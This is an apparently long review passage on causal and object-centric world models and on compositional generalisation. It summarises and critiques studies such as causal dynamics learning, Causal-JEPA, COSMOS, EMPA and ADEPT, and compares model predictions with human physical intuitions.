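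An agent's own actions are interventions, but a record of someone else's actions may mislead. Suppose a person pushes blocks only where the floor feels smooth, and the record leaves out the floor. Pushing then looks more effective than it is. Kori and Russo give the conditions under which a prediction conditioned on a recorded action also gives the effect of choosing that action. The data must include each action in the relevant states, and no unmeasured factor can influence both the action and the outcome. Choosing actions at random ensures the second condition.

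### Removing unnecessary dependencies

In a dense dynamics model, every variable in the next state can depend on every variable in the current one. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with a robot, two doors and a clock to show why this can be a problem. If a network uses the clock to predict the state of door A, it may make mistakes at times of day absent from its training data.

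Their method, causal dynamics learning (CDL), tests each possible dependency. To decide whether variable i affects variable j, it computes the average over the data of

log [ p(next j | action, full state) / p(next j | action, state without i) ]

If i adds no information, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is 0. If including the door raises the probability of what the block actually did from 0.5 to 0.95, the logarithm is 0.64. CDL keeps a dependency when the average logarithm exceeds a threshold. It trains one network per variable and hides different inputs from it, instead of training a separate network for every pair of variables.

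The order of events determines the direction of the arrows, because the current state can affect the next state but not the reverse. The proof that the tests find the right dependencies assumes that the state is fully observed, that variables don't affect each other within a single time step, and that there are no redundant variables, such as a robot arm's joint angles alongside its gripper position.

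Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments and gave it the true variables. In the chemical environment, changing the colour of one of ten objects changes the colours of others according to a hidden graph. CDL correctly judged whether a dependency existed in at least 99.1% of possible cases on each of three graphs. In the other environment, a robot arm shares a table with three cubes and three randomly drifting markers. CDL's accuracy there was 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for an earlier method that penalises dependencies. That still leaves about 54 errors among the 23 × 24 = 552 possible dependencies.

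The researchers then moved objects or markers to positions outside the training range and measured how accurately each model predicted the other variables. All the models had performed similarly on familiar states. On the new states, CDL's accuracy stayed about the same, while the dense models' accuracy fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex environments.

One of the dense models had the same architecture as CDL but used every input, so comparing the two gives good evidence that the gain came from removing dependencies. CDL also did no worse in training, because the inputs it removed, unlike the sensor reading, added no information.

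However, the researchers changed only variables that don't affect the ones they measured, which is the case where removing dependencies should help most. They did not test a change to the mechanism of a predicted variable, such as laying a carpet under the block.

### Hiding objects during training

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec et al., 2026) encourages a model to learn interactions without giving it a causal graph. A frozen encoder turns each video frame into a small set of vectors, called slots, meant to correspond to objects. During training, the system hides some objects in every frame of the recorded history except the first. The predictor has to reconstruct them from the other objects as well as predict the future. If one ball is hidden, for example, the sudden movement of another is a clue to where the hidden one went.

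The main comparison used the same architecture without this masking. On CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them, masking four of the seven slots raised accuracy over all questions from 82.8% to 89.4%. Accuracy on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if, for example, one object had been absent, rose from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different encoder, masking two slots raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but masking four lowered it to 34.1%.

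On Push-T, the block-pushing task, masking raised planning success from 76.0% to 88.7%. DINO-WM reached 91.3%, but it used a far larger input and took 5,763 seconds to evaluate 50 trajectories, compared with 673 seconds for Causal-JEPA.

These results show that masking helps, but they do not show that the model learned causal structure. Nam and colleagues explicitly do not claim to identify causes, and they did not test the model on data with a known causal graph. The masked objective can also reward the model for inferring causes from their effects. Inferring a hidden ball's path from the ball it later struck is like inferring the slide from the sensor reading. The main experiments did not change the environment between training and testing, so they are not evidence that the model would survive such a change.

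### Adding a causal layer

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) make a causal graph an explicit part of the model. They insert a layer between the encoder and the transition model, and train it to organise the state into variables linked by a graph without cycles. Where the simulator's true state is available, they add a training loss that ties the layer's output to that state.

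To test the layer, the researchers changed part of a simulated state, such as the position of one of three bodies attracting one another by gravity. They then reran the simulator and asked the model to pick the correct next observation from several candidates. Across eight base models, the average success rate on the gravity task rose from 12.4% to 23.7%. The largest gain was from 10.5% to 41.0%, and one model did not improve.

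Results on the other tasks were mixed. In a version of the chemical environment, one base model fell from 52.6% to 35.9% on the counterfactual test. Another fell from 99.5% to 16.0% on ordinary one-step predictions.

Ding and colleagues also ran the gravity test without the causal layer but with the rest of their training procedure. The base model scored 11.5%, the version without the layer 27.7%, and the full system 31.0%, so about 16 of the 19.5 percentage points gained came from something other than the causal layer. The size of the total gain is also uncertain, because what appears to be the same full system scored only 15.0% in the main comparison.

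### When most variables affect one another

CDL has an advantage only if there are dependencies to remove. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked whether there are any in eight standard robot simulations, including a running cheetah, a swimmer and a finger that spins an object. They used the simulator's own equations and a million steps of data per task to calculate, for each pair of variables, how much a tiny change in one would alter the other at the next step.

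In four of the eight tasks, there was an effect between every pair of state variables at some point. In the other four, 5% to 19% of the effects were always zero. In all eight tasks, every action affected every state variable at some point.

Many more effects were zero some of the time. Fewer variables affected one another when the finger was not touching the object, or when the string between a ball and a cup was slack. These periods typically lasted several steps and ended abruptly. A standard neural network did not learn this pattern well, even when the researchers trained it on the true effects, and its predictions did not improve significantly.

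The evidence comes from eight tasks, one simple type of network and the behaviour of trained agents. Most of the tasks involve bodies with connected parts, where a force on one joint moves the rest. A table with several separate cubes should have fewer dependencies.

Connected bodies also complicate the claim that a change alters few mechanisms, because the number altered depends on how we describe the system. If we attach a weight to a robot's foot, the motion of all the joints in its leg may change. A model with one mechanism per joint would need several corrections, while in a physical equation with the foot's mass as a parameter, we would only have to correct that number.

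### When the graph itself changes

Pushing opens an unlocked door but has no effect on a locked one. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a single causal graph is not enough. The link from pushing to opening seems to disappear when someone locks the door, although locks still work the same way.

If the state includes the lock, one mechanism can cover both cases:

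door_open′ := door_open or (push and not locked)

A single causal graph has to include the arrow from push to door_open even when the door is locked. If any two of ten objects can collide, the graph needs all 90 arrows between them, even if only one pair is touching at any moment. OneLife avoids this by giving its laws preconditions, so a law about collisions applies only to objects that are touching.

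Zhao and colleagues instead learn several graphs and a function that assigns each state to one of them. Their agent explores states where it is uncertain about the graph and intervenes on variables to check which links are active.

They tested this on a version of the chemical environment with states outside the training distribution. In one set-up, with two noisy variables, their method predicted 63.2% of outcomes correctly, compared with 35.6% for CDL, which uses a single graph. With six noisy variables, their method scored 50.0% and CDL 42.2%. FCDL, an earlier method with several graphs, scored 57.8% with two noisy variables and 47.7% with six. The differences between FCDL and the new method are smaller than the variation between runs, so the results support using several graphs more clearly than the new way of learning them.

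The method also requires the state to include whatever determines the active graph. If the state omits the lock, a locked door and an unlocked one look identical, and the function has to assign both to the same graph.

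## Does tying symbols to images give generalisation to new combinations?

Most of the systems discussed so far received their variables directly from a simulator or a game's memory. When the input is camera images, an encoder has to extract the variables, including in scenes unlike the training scenes. Researchers often hope that once the encoder correctly identifies "red" and "cube", the rest of the model will handle a red cube even if the training data contained none. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, call this an unverified assumption of neurosymbolic research and test it.

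### Counting the combinations

Five shapes and five colours give 25 combinations. Five objects, each with a different shape and colour, are enough to show every shape and colour once. The other 20 combinations are new.

A model trained on all 25 objects can also be given a group of them that never appeared together in training. There are 2,300 ways to choose three different objects from 25. If two of the three are stuck together, each group has three possible pairs, which makes 6,900 scenes. A new combination of relations puts familiar objects into a familiar relation, such as "stuck to", in a pattern that never occurred in training.

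### Correct symbols can leave the rule open

Suppose every cube in the training data is red and every ball is blue. When the agent pushes them, the cubes stay put and the balls roll. A new blue cube will stay put if shape determines the outcome and roll if colour does. The training data fit both rules, and correctly labelling the new object as blue and a cube does not help the agent choose between them.

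More varied data help, but only with an assumption about how the attributes combine. Suppose a push moves a red ball 4 cm, a blue ball 6 cm and a red cube 1 cm. If the effects of shape and colour add, a blue cube will move 1 + (6 − 4) = 3 cm. If they multiply, it will move 1 × 6/4 = 1.5 cm.

With five shapes and five colours, an additive rule has nine free parameters, so nine well-chosen pairs determine the outcome for all 25 objects. Five pairs with no shape or colour in common are not enough. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reviews several proofs of compositional generalisation that rely on this kind of additivity.

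Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) proved in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that relations raise the same problem, even for a model that has the true symbols and knows which objects are related. In their example, a car brakes if any signal controlling it shows "walk" or any pedestrian in its path is crossing, except that noise reverses the outcome 20% of the time. No car in the training scene has more than one signal, so a rule that replaces "any signal" with "an odd number of signals" fits the data equally well.

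In a new scene, two signals control the car, both show "walk", and nobody is crossing. The car brakes with probability 0.8 under the original rule and 0.2 under the alternative.

Ejaz and Bareinboim also give conditions under which a prediction carries over to a new car. All cars must follow the same rule, no hidden factor may influence both the car and the things that affect it, and the training scenes must include a car whose inputs cover those of the new car. Knowing the form of the rule can replace the last condition. For example, if the rule depends only on whether any signal shows "walk", cars with one signal provide enough data.

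One test of this used neural networks with no built-in knowledge of how signals combine. After training on one scene, the networks made accurate estimates for cars in another scene when the cars' signals and pedestrians matched those in the training examples or were fewer. The estimates were poor for a car with two signals when no training car had more than one, but adding a second training scene fixed this.

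### One vector per object

An object-centric encoder turns a scene into slots, the per-object vectors that Causal-JEPA used. Slot Attention, a widely used method, computes a vector for each small patch of the image. Each patch divides its weight among the slots, each slot is updated with a weighted average of the patches, and these two steps repeat. A decoder then draws a picture from each slot and combines the pictures. Training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original image, so nobody has to label the objects.

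Separate slots let a model apply the same rule to any object. But the encoder is still a trained network, and its training may not determine what it does with an unseen scene. Suppose every training image has a triangle on the left and a circle on the right, both at the same height as each other. An encoder could store the average of the two heights in both slots and be right on every training image. Given a triangle at height 1 and a circle at height 3, it would return a height of 2 for both.

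### Conditions for a guarantee

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved that an encoder and decoder can handle unseen combinations of objects under these conditions:

- The training images show each object in every configuration, such as every position, size and colour, though not alongside every configuration of the other objects. The training scenes also form a convex set, which means that there are no gaps between them.
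- Each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, so objects do not hide or shade one another. Pixels of the same object share information, and the image determines the scene.
- The decoder draws each slot separately and adds the pictures: image = φ₁(slot 1) + φ₂(slot 2) + … On the training scenes, each pixel it draws also depends on only one slot at a time.
- The encoder recovers the correct slots from pictures of new combinations, as well as from the training images.

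To meet the last condition, training mixes slots from different images, draws the mixture and passes the picture back to the encoder. In the example above, the decoder would draw a triangle at height 1 with a circle at height 3. The faulty encoder returns 2 for both heights, which gives a loss of (2 − 1)² + (2 − 3)² = 2. Training can then correct the error.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the idea on images of two simple shapes that never overlapped, training on only a narrow band of combinations. They scored how well the slots captured each object's true attributes, where 1 is perfect. Standard Slot Attention scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.81 on unseen ones. An additive decoder raised the score on unseen combinations only to 0.83. Adding the training on mixed slots raised it to 0.92, and starting the slots from fixed rather than random values raised it to 0.94.

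This guarantee covers new combinations of whole objects. Training must still include all 25 kinds of object, so the guarantee would not apply to a red cube if the model had never seen one in training.

### When objects share pixels

Animals hide parts of the background, so real photographs break the condition that each pixel depends on one object. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) studied a wider class of images in which objects can interact to a limited degree. They showed that a decoder then needs only a simple restriction on how its slots interact, and this restriction is the same for every scene. The corresponding restriction on an encoder depends on the geometry of all possible images, including unseen ones, so designers cannot build it in.

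Three encoders were trained from scratch on photorealistic synthetic images of one or two animals against a background. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

| New combination | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 99.8–100% | 0.002–7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 99.9–100% | 53.2–64.8% |
| Two animals | 99.9–100% | 95.9–99.9% |

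In the images with new animal pairs, the animals never overlapped. The high scores on these images fit the theory, which is more favourable to encoders when objects do not share pixels.

Encoders pretrained on very large image collections did much better on new backgrounds. Training on mixed slots also helped, without extra data, as did a search that adjusted the slots until the decoder's picture matched the image. But Brady and colleagues could not use mixed slots for new textures, because each slot contained the whole animal, including its texture.

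### New pairs of attributes

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) directly tested generalisation to unseen combinations of attributes. One of their three image sets had 192 kinds of object, each a different combination of shape, size and material. They kept 20% of the kinds for testing and trained models to answer questions about scenes whose objects came from 80%, 40% or 20% of the 192 kinds. They compared DINOv2, a pretrained encoder that produces 256 vectors per image, with a version that compresses its output into seven slots.

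| Accuracy on unseen combinations | 80% in training | 40% in training | 20% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small answering model, DINOv2 | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Small answering model, slots | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| Larger answering model, DINOv2 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Larger answering model, slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

Slots clearly helped the small model. With the larger one, the differences were small and did not consistently favour slots. The variety of objects in training mattered more than either choice.

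Kapl and colleagues then removed perception from the test by giving the answering model the true properties of every object. The model was almost perfect on familiar combinations. On unseen combinations, it was also almost perfect after training on 80% of the objects, but it struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on only 20%. The model answered questions rather than predicting the next state, but a neural transition model given correct symbols could fail in the same way.

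### COSMOS: symbols that choose the rule

Sehgal, Grayeli and colleagues (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Grounding for Compositional World Models*, built COSMOS, an early attempt to attach symbols to slots automatically. It predicts the next image in a two-dimensional world where an agent pushes coloured shapes. Heavier shapes can push lighter ones, and an object's shape determines its weight. COSMOS works as follows:

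1. Segment Anything, a pretrained model that outlines objects, separates the image into one region per object. Another network turns each region into a vector, S.
2. CLIP, a frozen pretrained model that matches images with words, picks the best-fitting colour and shape for each object from a fixed list. A separate calculation adds the object's position. COSMOS replaces each label with a learned vector and joins these into a symbol vector.
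3. An attention step matches each action to the object it moves.
4. Each rule has a learned vector, R, and its own small neural network. A further attention step compares the rule vectors with the symbol vectors. It selects a rule r, an object p to update and a second object c that may influence it.
5. The rule's network computes the change: Sₚ ← Sₚ + networkᵣ(Sₚ, S꜀, Rᵣ).

COSMOS repeats the labelling, selection and update when several objects interact, and a decoder then generates the next image. Because the symbols select the rule, a rule for black objects that meet circles can apply to a black object that has never met one. However, the symbols are used only for this selection. The update works on S, whose individual numbers have no stated meaning, and a person cannot read the rule networks either.

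The first of three tests, "New groups", uses familiar objects that never appeared together in training. In "Sticky", two adjacent objects of the same colour move as one, and different objects stick together at test time. In "Team", all objects of the same colour move together. None of the tests includes an unseen combination of shape and colour.

The two baselines were a graph neural network, in which every object can affect every other, and COSMOS without its symbols. All three models used the same method to find objects. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted image, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three training runs.

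| Test | COSMOS | Without symbols | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, 3 objects | 0.77 | 3.51 | 9.89 |
| New groups, 5 objects | 0.41 | 2.45 | 12.0 |
| Sticky, 3 objects | 4.23 | 11.4 | 7.94 |
| Sticky, 5 objects | 4.15 | 6.07 | 6.21 |
| Team, 3 objects | 4.60 | 12.4 | 8.92 |
| Team, 5 objects | 5.53 | 9.64 | 7.01 |

COSMOS had the lowest error in every row, but with five sticky objects the standard deviation across its runs (3.21) was larger than its lead over either baseline.

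Pixel error also depends on both how well a model predicts motion and how well it draws images. During training, the version without symbols became worse at redrawing even the current image. On Sticky with three objects, its redrawing error was 7.72, against 0.49 for COSMOS. Subtracting these from the prediction errors leaves about 3.7 for both models. This is only a rough check, because the two kinds of error do not add up exactly, but it suggests that most of COSMOS's gain with three objects came from better drawing. With five objects, the same subtraction leaves 2.5 for COSMOS and 3.6 for the version without symbols.

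A planning test gives better evidence about motion because it compared object positions rather than pixels. Sehgal and colleagues report that plans made with COSMOS deviated least from the goal in every dataset.

They also tried using the symbol vectors in place of S in the update. On new groups of three objects, the error rose to 12.1, compared with 3.51 without any symbols. They suggest that the network overfitted to the attribute combinations in its training data. If so, representing an object as separate symbols did not stop the network from memorising particular combinations.

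### Separating grounding from reasoning

Shahid and Rothe used images of logic puzzles to study the two abilities. Their models have to read symbols from an image and apply rules to them. They are not world models, because nothing moves in the puzzles and there are no actions.

The iterative logic tensor network (iLTN) gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If "this cell contains 3" has truth 0.9 and "that cell contains 5" has truth 0.8, the truth of both together is max(0, 0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.7. A program can then calculate how well a proposed solution satisfies the rules and which small changes would improve it.

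iLTN starts by estimating the probability of each digit in each cell. It adjusts these probabilities to fit the rules better, moves towards definite digits and repeats the process until a small network stops it. Training compares the probabilities with the correct solution after every step.

The researchers compared the full system with a "grounding-only" model, which goes from the image to the solution in one step. Both learned to recognise about 95% of the digits used in training.

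| Task | In training | In the test | Full iLTN | Grounding-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New symbols | Clues from 0 to 4 | Clues from 5 to 9 | 31 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| New relations | Sudoku, where digits must differ | KenKen, which adds arithmetic | 52% | 22% |
| Longer reasoning | Easier puzzles | Hard puzzles | 36% | 4% |

In the second task, the researchers supplied the arithmetic rules at test time, so the model had to use new rules but not discover them.

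A third, "reasoning-only" model received the correct symbols instead of an image. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the rules and 0.40 for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 for the full system. Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for compositional generalisation, and that reasoning needs its own training objective.

### How far does that conclusion reach?

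The comparison with the grounding-only model is weaker evidence than the name suggests, because that model was trained on finished solutions and so also had to learn to reason, though in a single step. It also differed from iLTN in architecture and in how much feedback it received. Its low scores show the value of repeated steps with feedback, but they do not isolate the effect of grounding. Kapl and colleagues ran a cleaner test by supplying the true properties, and their result supports the claim that grounding is not sufficient.

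More fundamentally, the experiment cannot show that grounding is necessary, because it did not remove grounding. The reasoning-only model already had correct symbols. Shahid and Rothe suggest that training on uncertain readings made the full system more robust. That is plausible, but it would be an effect of training and would not show that symbols need the right meanings.

Shahid and Rothe's own results on new digits count against the claim that grounding is necessary for generalisation. Both models almost always named the digits 5 to 9 wrongly, so these symbols were not grounded, yet iLTN solved 31 of the 50 puzzles. They explain that iLTN's internal vectors still differed enough to tell the digits apart, which is all that Sudoku's rule requires. If we swap every 7 and 8 in a correct Sudoku solution, the digits in each row, column and box still differ. The same swap can make a KenKen solution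 wrong, because a sum depends on which digits are in it.

Recombining objects does not always require named symbols either. One of the encoders that Brady and colleagues tested learned its slots without labels and reached 99.9% on new pairs of animals. The researchers used labels only afterwards, to read out what the slots contained.

Whether grounding is enough for generalisation to new combinations depends on where the transition rules come from. Correct symbols are enough for the hand-written program for the room, but not for a model that learns its rules from training combinations that fit more than one set of rules.

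## Why do structured models' predictions fit human expectations?

When training data fit more than one set of rules, the learner's assumptions determine which rules it learns, and this is true of people too. Someone who has seen one red crate slide across a room will expect the next one to slide too, although it might be bolted to the floor. A model that makes the same assumptions as people will make the same predictions, even where the data allow others.

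### Three explanations

Designers may have built human assumptions into the model. PoE-World, for example, receives its objects already sorted into types. People may also predict by running a structured model of the scene in their heads. Or the agreement may come partly from how the prediction is expressed. "The block stops because the door is shut" is easier to agree with than a vector of 192 numbers, even if both lead to the same predicted image.

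All three explanations could be true at once, but they call for different tests.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Designers built in human assumptions | Remove an assumption from the model, or build a world where it is false, and see whether the match with people disappears |
| People use similar models | Check whether the model reproduces people's mistakes as well as their correct answers |
| Outputs use people's own terms | Keep the predictions the same, change the wording, and see whether people still agree |

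Language models are another source of human assumptions. When a language model writes the transition rules, nobody has to program in the expectation that walls are solid, because the language model has learned it from human text. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, note that language models contain general knowledge and even knowledge of specific games, but that their errors are very unlike people's. Code from a language model may therefore fit human expectations in ordinary situations but not in unusual ones.

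### Taking familiar cues away

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on different assumptions when playing a video game. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. The researchers made several versions with the same shortest route, and most of the changes affected only how the game looked. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

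| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
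| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are missing | 20 minutes | 40 |

Players used the pictures to work out what to do as well as what to avoid. Nearly everyone in the original game went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. So many players dropped out of the hardest version that the researchers more than doubled the pay to encourage people to finish. The 20-minute average may therefore understate how hard it was.

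To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent with no knowledge of keys or ladders on smaller versions of the game. The agent did equally well without the familiar pictures, without a clear distinction between objects and decoys, and with disguised empty space, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute the increase to the agent's convolutional network, a type of neural network whose design favours treating similar-looking patches alike.

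Apart from the version with no cues, people slowed down most when they could not tell which things were objects, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike. A structured model that receives a list of typed objects has both pieces of information before it starts learning. This supports the first explanation, because designers are supplying assumptions that people use. It is only weak evidence that people run structured models in their heads, since any learner that relied on the same cues would do worse without them.

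### EMPA: learning a game from a few collisions

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, EMPA, built around such assumptions and compares its learning with people's. EMPA played 90 short video games, and 300 people played six each. Every object was a block of a single colour, and the colours varied from person to person, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight. But people could still see which things were objects and which objects were alike.

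EMPA received a symbolic list of the objects, with their classes and locations, and the events that occurred when objects touched. The researchers also told it which object it controlled, what that object could do and which objects were walls, but it had to learn that walls block movement. People knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. Tsividis and colleagues argue that EMPA could have learned the extra facts itself, though this would have taken more computation.

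EMPA describes each game in a subset of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A description has three parts:

- how each class of object moves when nothing touches it
- what happens when objects of two given classes collide, such as one pushing or destroying the other
- which class of object has to run out for the player to win or lose.

With ten classes of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions are possible. EMPA can still learn quickly because it assumes that a collision between the same two classes always has the same effect, apart from conditions such as whether the player is carrying a key. Suppose that 14 effects are equally likely before the first collision, that exactly one is correct, and that an observation has probability 0.99 under the correct rule and 0.01 under each of the others. After one collision, the probability of the correct rule is

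0.99 / (0.99 + 13 × 0.01) = 88%

After a second collision, it is 99.9%. In practice, EMPA keeps only the best collision rule for each case and adds a condition when an observation contradicts that rule.

This assumption also determines where EMPA explores. Six classes of object make 15 pairs, so EMPA plans routes that cause each kind of contact it has not yet observed. If it learns that it can remove objects of some class, it also tries to remove all of them, in case that wins the game.

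EMPA plans by simulating sequences of actions in its best model of the game. If the player wins by collecting every diamond, then collecting one diamond counts as a subgoal, and moving closer to the nearest diamond earns a small reward within the simulation. EMPA discards simulated states that contain nothing new. It plans again if it ends up somewhere unexpected, or if a nearby dangerous object moves unexpectedly.

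### How closely did EMPA match people?

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. One who wins two levels in the same number of steps scores 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. It did better than people on roughly two-thirds of the games and worse on roughly a third. In Bait, for example, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had not won the other three after a million. DDQN was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 of the 90 games.

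The range of efficiency counted as matching people is very wide, since an agent at the top learns 100 times as efficiently as one at the bottom. Some differences between EMPA and people also partly cancel out in this comparison. EMPA reacts faster than most people, and its games waited for each move while people's games kept running. But it may keep looking for new ways to win after finding one, because it does not know that games usually have only one.

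However, EMPA's behaviour resembled people's in finer detail. EMPA and people both took short, direct paths to particular objects and touched deadly ones only a handful of times, whereas DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times. These comparisons use actions rather than words, so familiar terms in EMPA's output cannot explain the match.

With random actions in place of its planned exploration, EMPA failed badly on games that require a long sequence of steps before the player can discover how to win. It also failed more often without subgoals or without the small rewards for getting closer to a goal. Its efficiency therefore depended on built-in ways of exploring and planning as well as on its model of the game.

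### Games written in the model's own language

EMPA succeeded partly because the rules it can consider include the true rules of almost all 90 games, or something very close to them. The games come from a video-game competition whose games are all written in VGDL, or imitate its style, and EMPA searches for rules in a subset of VGDL. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach might not work as well in environments that fit its possible models less closely. Ahmed and colleagues similarly point out that EMPA can learn only simple rules about collisions, and that researchers usually have to design the set of possible rules by hand for each domain. Their own system instead has a language model write the rules in Python, one form of the program learning described earlier.

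The objection weakens the claim that EMPA learns like a person in general. But it does not explain why people, who had never seen a VGDL description, learned the same games in a few hundred steps. They must have brought suitable assumptions with them. One likely reason their assumptions fit is that human designers made the games for human players, so VGDL and the games match the players' expectation that things happen when objects touch.

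A fairer test would include cases that violate that idea, such as a switch that opens a door on the far side of the room or two identical crates that behave differently. EMPA's collision rules cannot express either case, while people would probably slow down and then adapt. Dubey and colleagues similarly found that people could still finish a game in which no two platforms or ladders looked alike, though they took about four times as long.

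### Simulating a tower of blocks

People's mistakes provide a stronger test of whether they use similar models. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people predict physical events with something like a video game's physics engine, starting from an uncertain estimate of where objects are.

In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. For each tower, the model shifted the blocks slightly at random, added forces about as strong as a light tap, and simulated what would happen. It repeated this many times and averaged the proportion of blocks that fell.

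Noise in perceived positions can change a physics engine's prediction about whether a tower stands. A block 10 cm wide whose centre is 4.5 cm to the right of the centre of the block below stays up, because its centre is still 0.5 cm inside the edge of its support. If an observer's estimate of the 4.5 cm has a standard deviation of 2 cm, it will exceed 5 cm about 40% of the time, and in those simulations the block falls. If a tower has five joints like this and the errors are independent, all five hold in only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of simulations. The engine would then nearly always predict a fall, although with exact positions it would predict that the tower stands.

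The experiment included a delicately balanced tower of this kind. It stands under exact physics, but people rated it among the least stable, as the noisy model predicted. Across the 60 towers, people's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the noisy simulations and 0.64 with the exact ones. Battaglia and colleagues chose the noise levels that best fitted people's ratings, which helped the noisy model, but they also report that a single framework fitted five different tasks.

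The noisy model's mistakes come from its estimate of the state rather than its transition rules, so it can make a wrong prediction about a finely balanced tower even when those rules are close to real physics.

A strong correlation between a model's predictions and people's judgements does not prove that people run simulations. *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability* describes a rival theory, that people apply rules learned from similar cases. Someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall from a table may expect a half-supported plate to fall too. However, a rule based only on height would not explain people's judgements of the towers. Two of the towers that Battaglia and colleagues discuss were equally tall, yet people judged one much less likely to fall, which matched the model's prediction.

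### ADEPT and the vanishing cube

Infants look longer at events that seem impossible, so psychologists can use looking time to study their expectations. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei et al., 2019) applies the same idea to models. Its system, ADEPT, measures how surprising a video is.

In ADEPT, a neural network first finds the objects and reduces each to a rough shape. Large, thin objects become flat boxes, and everything else becomes an ellipsoid. ADEPT then keeps many guesses about the scene, including objects hidden behind a screen. A physics engine moves each guess forward, and guesses that fit the next image better receive more weight. At every step, the model also includes a very small chance that an object appears, disappears or changes speed for no reason, which it needs to recover after an impossible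 event.

Surprise at each moment is

−ln p(what the model sees | what it has seen so far)

and the score for a video is the highest value reached. Suppose a cube goes behind a screen, the screen drops and nothing is there. If the model gave this a probability of 0.001, the surprise is 6.9. If the cube is still there and the model gave that a probability of 0.9, the surprise is only 0.1.

Smith and colleagues used eight scenarios based on experiments with infants, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or a screen rotating through a solid object. They paired each impossible video with similar but possible ones. ADEPT was the only model to tell the two apart better than chance in all eight scenarios, and it did so about as often as people. Its training videos contained no collisions, and all the test objects were new to it. The other models had no explicit representation of objects.

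The comparison used adults although the theory was about infants, and NeurIPS's meta-review (2019) of the paper called for more justification of this choice. The difference matters because ADEPT represents shapes only roughly, so it might not detect a cube turning into another compact object behind the screen. Smith and colleagues liken this to young infants, who also tend to miss changes of shape. An adult would notice the change, so ADEPT's prediction would match infants' expectations but not adults'.

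Models without named parts can also show human-like surprise. LeWorldModel, for example, reacted strongly to teleported objects and less to changes of colour. But Maes and colleagues did not test it on ADEPT's scenarios, which require a model to remember objects that have gone out of view.

### Writing a model for each situation

EMPA and ADEPT can only use the kinds of variable their designers gave them, whereas people can take account of almost anything, including a rower's old oars or an energy drink. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes a new probabilistic program for each situation.

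A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, reads a short story about a sports tournament and translates the results and questions into code. It then lists other relevant knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and works out which variables depend on which. It uses this to write a program that assigns probabilities to each athlete's strength and effort. The computer runs the program many times, keeps only the runs that agree with the results in the story, and uses those runs to answer the questions.

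The stories covered tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. People estimated, for example, how strong an athlete was, how hard the athlete tried in one match and who would win the next. They entered five answers to each question, so the researchers could compare the spread of people's judgements as well as the average. In the first experiment, the researchers told 78 people how strength and effort combine. In the second, 80 people had to work this out themselves. In the third, 20 people judged stories with details, such as injuries, that other people had added.

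In all three experiments, the programs' answers were generally about as close to people's average answers as two halves of the participants were to each other. The programs matched people's answers better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in words. This advantage was largest in the third experiment. In biathlon, though, both approaches matched people's answers about equally well.

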